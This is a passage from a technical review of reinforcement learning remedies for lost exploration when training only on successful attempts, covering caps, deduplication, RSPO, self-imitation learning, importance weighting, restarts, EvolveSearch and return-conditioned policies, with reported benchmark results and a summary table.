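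Another solution is to remove near-duplicates before applying the cap. If the learner keeps one answer per method, as Yuan and colleagues did by comparing lists of equations, rounding always stays in the training set and its share rises from a ninth to a half. But a lucky guess also counts as a distinct method, so it can gain as much weight as a sound solution that appeared 80 times.

Most published methods combine a cap with other filters, which makes the cap's effect hard to measure. With three explorers, ExpDis reached an average pass@1 of 49.47 when it kept the shortest good answer per problem and 48.95 when it kept every correct one. The difference is small, and pass@1 does not measure variety.

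A stricter rule is to accept only attempts that differ from earlier solutions. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022) built such a method, RSPO, for games and simulated robots in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*. They train one policy, store it, and train another that has to behave differently. For each new attempt, they sum −log π(a | s) over its actions separately for each stored policy π. If every sum exceeds a threshold, the attempt receives the task's normal reward. Otherwise, they replace that reward with one for actions that the stored policies would seldom take.

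Monster-Hunt, one of the tests of RSPO, is a clear case of lock-in. Two players each gain 5 if they meet a monster together, but a player who meets it alone loses 2. An apple is always worth 2, so early experience favours apples. In 20 separate runs, ordinary policy gradients found only the apple strategy. Over 20 rounds, RSPO also found strategies where the players wait together in a corner or at an edge, as well as the best strategy, where they chase the monster together.

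The reward for rejected attempts was essential in this game. Without it, the share of accepted attempts stayed low throughout training, because the new policy kept repeating the old strategy and had little to learn from. In a simpler navigation task with four goals, the filter alone was enough to find all four.

RSPO needs a full training run for each new strategy, and the threshold takes some tuning. It produces several specialists instead of one varied policy, so a user who wants a single model would still have to combine them. The novelty test is also weaker for language models. A paraphrase of an old solution can be very improbable under the old policy, and long answers score higher just because they contain more tokens. For example, a 500-token answer scores 53 if each token has a probability of 0.9, while a 50-token answer scores 35 if each token has a probability of 0.5.

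### Changing the update

*Self-Imitation Learning* (Oh, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that stores past attempts and imitates an action only if it led to more reward than expected. It weights each action by max(R − V, 0), where R is the reward that followed and V is the current estimate of the situation's value. If rewards are 0 or 1, an accurate V equals the success rate. Suppose a model succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts at an easy task and 5 of 100 at a hard one. Each easy success has a weight of 0.1 and each hard success a weight of 0.95, so the total weights are 9 for the easy task and 4.75 for the hard one. Successes on a mastered task have almost no effect, which also slows drift.

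Self-imitation can help exploration when one reward is a step towards another. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must pick up a key before opening a door. A2C, an ordinary policy gradient method with a critic, often reached the key by chance, but not reliably. With self-imitation added, it soon learned to fetch the key every time and from there discovered the door. Across 49 Atari games, self-imitation raised A2C's median score from 96 to 139 percent of a human player's.

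Self-imitation did not help on *Venture*, where A2C never earned any reward and so had nothing to imitate. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states produced a positive score there. On a few other games, including *James Bond* and *Star Gunner*, self-imitation sped up early learning but left the policy stuck on an inferior strategy. Oh and colleagues found that weakening self-imitation later in training solved this.

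In a small grid world with two apples near the start and a treasure behind a locked door, many agents learned to collect only the apples. Only agents that combined self-imitation with a bonus for reaching rarely visited squares reliably found the best route. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) uses a similar combination for language models that act over many steps, because self-imitation alone made their entropy collapse.

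The theory behind the rule assumes a deterministic environment, in which a high past return proves that the policy could do at least as well again. When outcomes depend on chance, the rule can favour gambles. If V is 0.6 in the earlier choice between a certain 0.6 and a 30 percent chance of 1, the safe action has zero weight, while the gamble has a weight of 0.4 whenever it wins. The ordinary A2C updates in Oh and colleagues' method can counteract this because they also learn from the gamble's losses.

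Importance weighting addresses the gap between the policy in training and the older policy that produced the data. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that imitating successes maximises a lower bound on the expected reward when rewards are sparse. This holds because the ratio x of an answer's current probability to its old one is at least 1 + log x. The two are equal at x = 1, but at x = 5 the bound is only 2.6. Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by weighting some successes more than others. In the form that *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes, the weight is x, limited to between 0.2 and 1.8.

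Learning then follows the current policy more closely, but this may reduce variety. Suppose column addition has risen from 30 to 50 percent of attempts and rounding from 15 to 20 percent. Dividing each new share by the old one gives weights of 1.67 and 1.33, so column addition, which has grown more, is also reinforced more strongly. Plain imitation would aim for the original ratio of two to one. Qin and Springenberg report that the weighted method scored 66.7 percent on AIME 2024 and call it competitive with more advanced reinforcement learning algorithms. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports a score of 17.6 percent for the same method on the same test. The gap is so large that the two set-ups must have differed in more than the weighting.

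Restarting from the original model each round is a simpler change. The new data still come from the latest policy, so a method that no longer appears in the samples does not return to the training set. However, the original model still gives that method some probability, and brief training may preserve part of that probability. Fitting the data completely would remove this benefit. Each restart also repeats earlier training. Zelikman and colleagues began with 40 training steps and raised the number by 20 percent each round, but they had to stop raising it at the 30th round, when it had reached 7,912.

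*EvolveSearch* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested restarts as part of a larger method for training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions by searching the web. Each round trained the model on 8,000 new questions with a modified GRPO, then kept the correct attempt with the most searches for each question. It then fine-tuned the original model on the 2,000 attempts with the most searches, selected from these and earlier rounds' attempts. The next round started from this fine-tuned model.

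After three rounds, EvolveSearch answered 76.2 percent of questions correctly on four familiar collections, compared with 73.8 percent for GRPO alone on the same data. On three unfamiliar collections, EvolveSearch scored 53.7 percent and GRPO alone scored 53.2 percent. On the familiar questions, GRPO alone peaked in the second round and then declined. Restarting with selected successes may have prevented that decline, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of restarting from the effect of selecting successes, and it doesn't measure pass@k.

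### Giving failures another label

Return-conditioned policies keep failed attempts in the training data, labelled with their low scores. In *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019), the learner picks a target score, makes an attempt with that target as an input, and stores the attempt with the score it achieved. It then trains on all the stored attempts and raises the range of targets towards the best scores so far. Another version labels each action with its advantage instead of the attempt's total score.

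On four control tasks, the advantage version beat TRPO and roughly matched or beat PPO, but it trailed the strongest methods of the time. Labelling with total scores worked less well on all four. The network also needed a special design to ensure that the target affected its output.

Exploration depends on the network acting sensibly when given a target score higher than is usual in its training data. Kumar and colleagues say that this works only some of the time, and they expect exploration to be a major challenge. With rewards of 0 and 1, no target is higher than success, so setting the highest target produces the success-conditioned policy, with no extra pressure to try anything new.

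Relabelling failures as successes at another goal can also help exploration. If a model playing Countdown aims for 24 but its calculation comes to 31, the calculation is a correct solution for a target of 31, and the learner can imitate it under that target. This provides examples before the first real success, which no method of selecting among successes can do. The survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes episodic self-imitation learning, which changes the goals of failed attempts and then imitates only the good relabelled attempts. Relabelling works best if the new goals resemble the intended ones, and it can bias the policy when chance affects the outcome. It is also hard to apply when a wrong result doesn't answer any natural question, as with most faulty proofs.

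### Which remedies still ignore failures?

ExpDis and EvolveSearch have the clearest direct comparisons with GRPO, and both use failures in their reinforcement learning stages. Several methods that predate GRPO also learn from failures, usually by running an ordinary policy gradient method alongside the filter.

| Remedy | Does it learn from failures? | Direct comparison with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
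| STaR's hints | No, but it retries failed questions with the answer | Predates GRPO |
| Caps and removal of duplicates | No | Only as part of ExpDis and EvolveSearch |
| ExpDis | Yes, when training both explorer and student | Higher pass@1 than GRPO, and higher pass@64 than DAPO |
| EvolveSearch | Yes, in its GRPO stage | More accurate after three rounds |
| RSPO | Yes, through PPO | Predates GRPO |
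| Self-imitation learning | Yes, through A2C or PPO | Predates GRPO |
| Reward-conditioned policies | Yes, as examples of low scores | Predates GRPO |

Adaptive sampling, importance weighting, restarts and averaging the successes within each task can all be used when training only on successes. But neither ExpDis nor EvolveSearch shows that such changes would be enough by themselves to keep exploration alive. ExpDis without the student's DAPO stage comes closest to a test, but Punjwani and Goldblum report only its accuracy on one set of 30 problems, not whether the student kept its variety.
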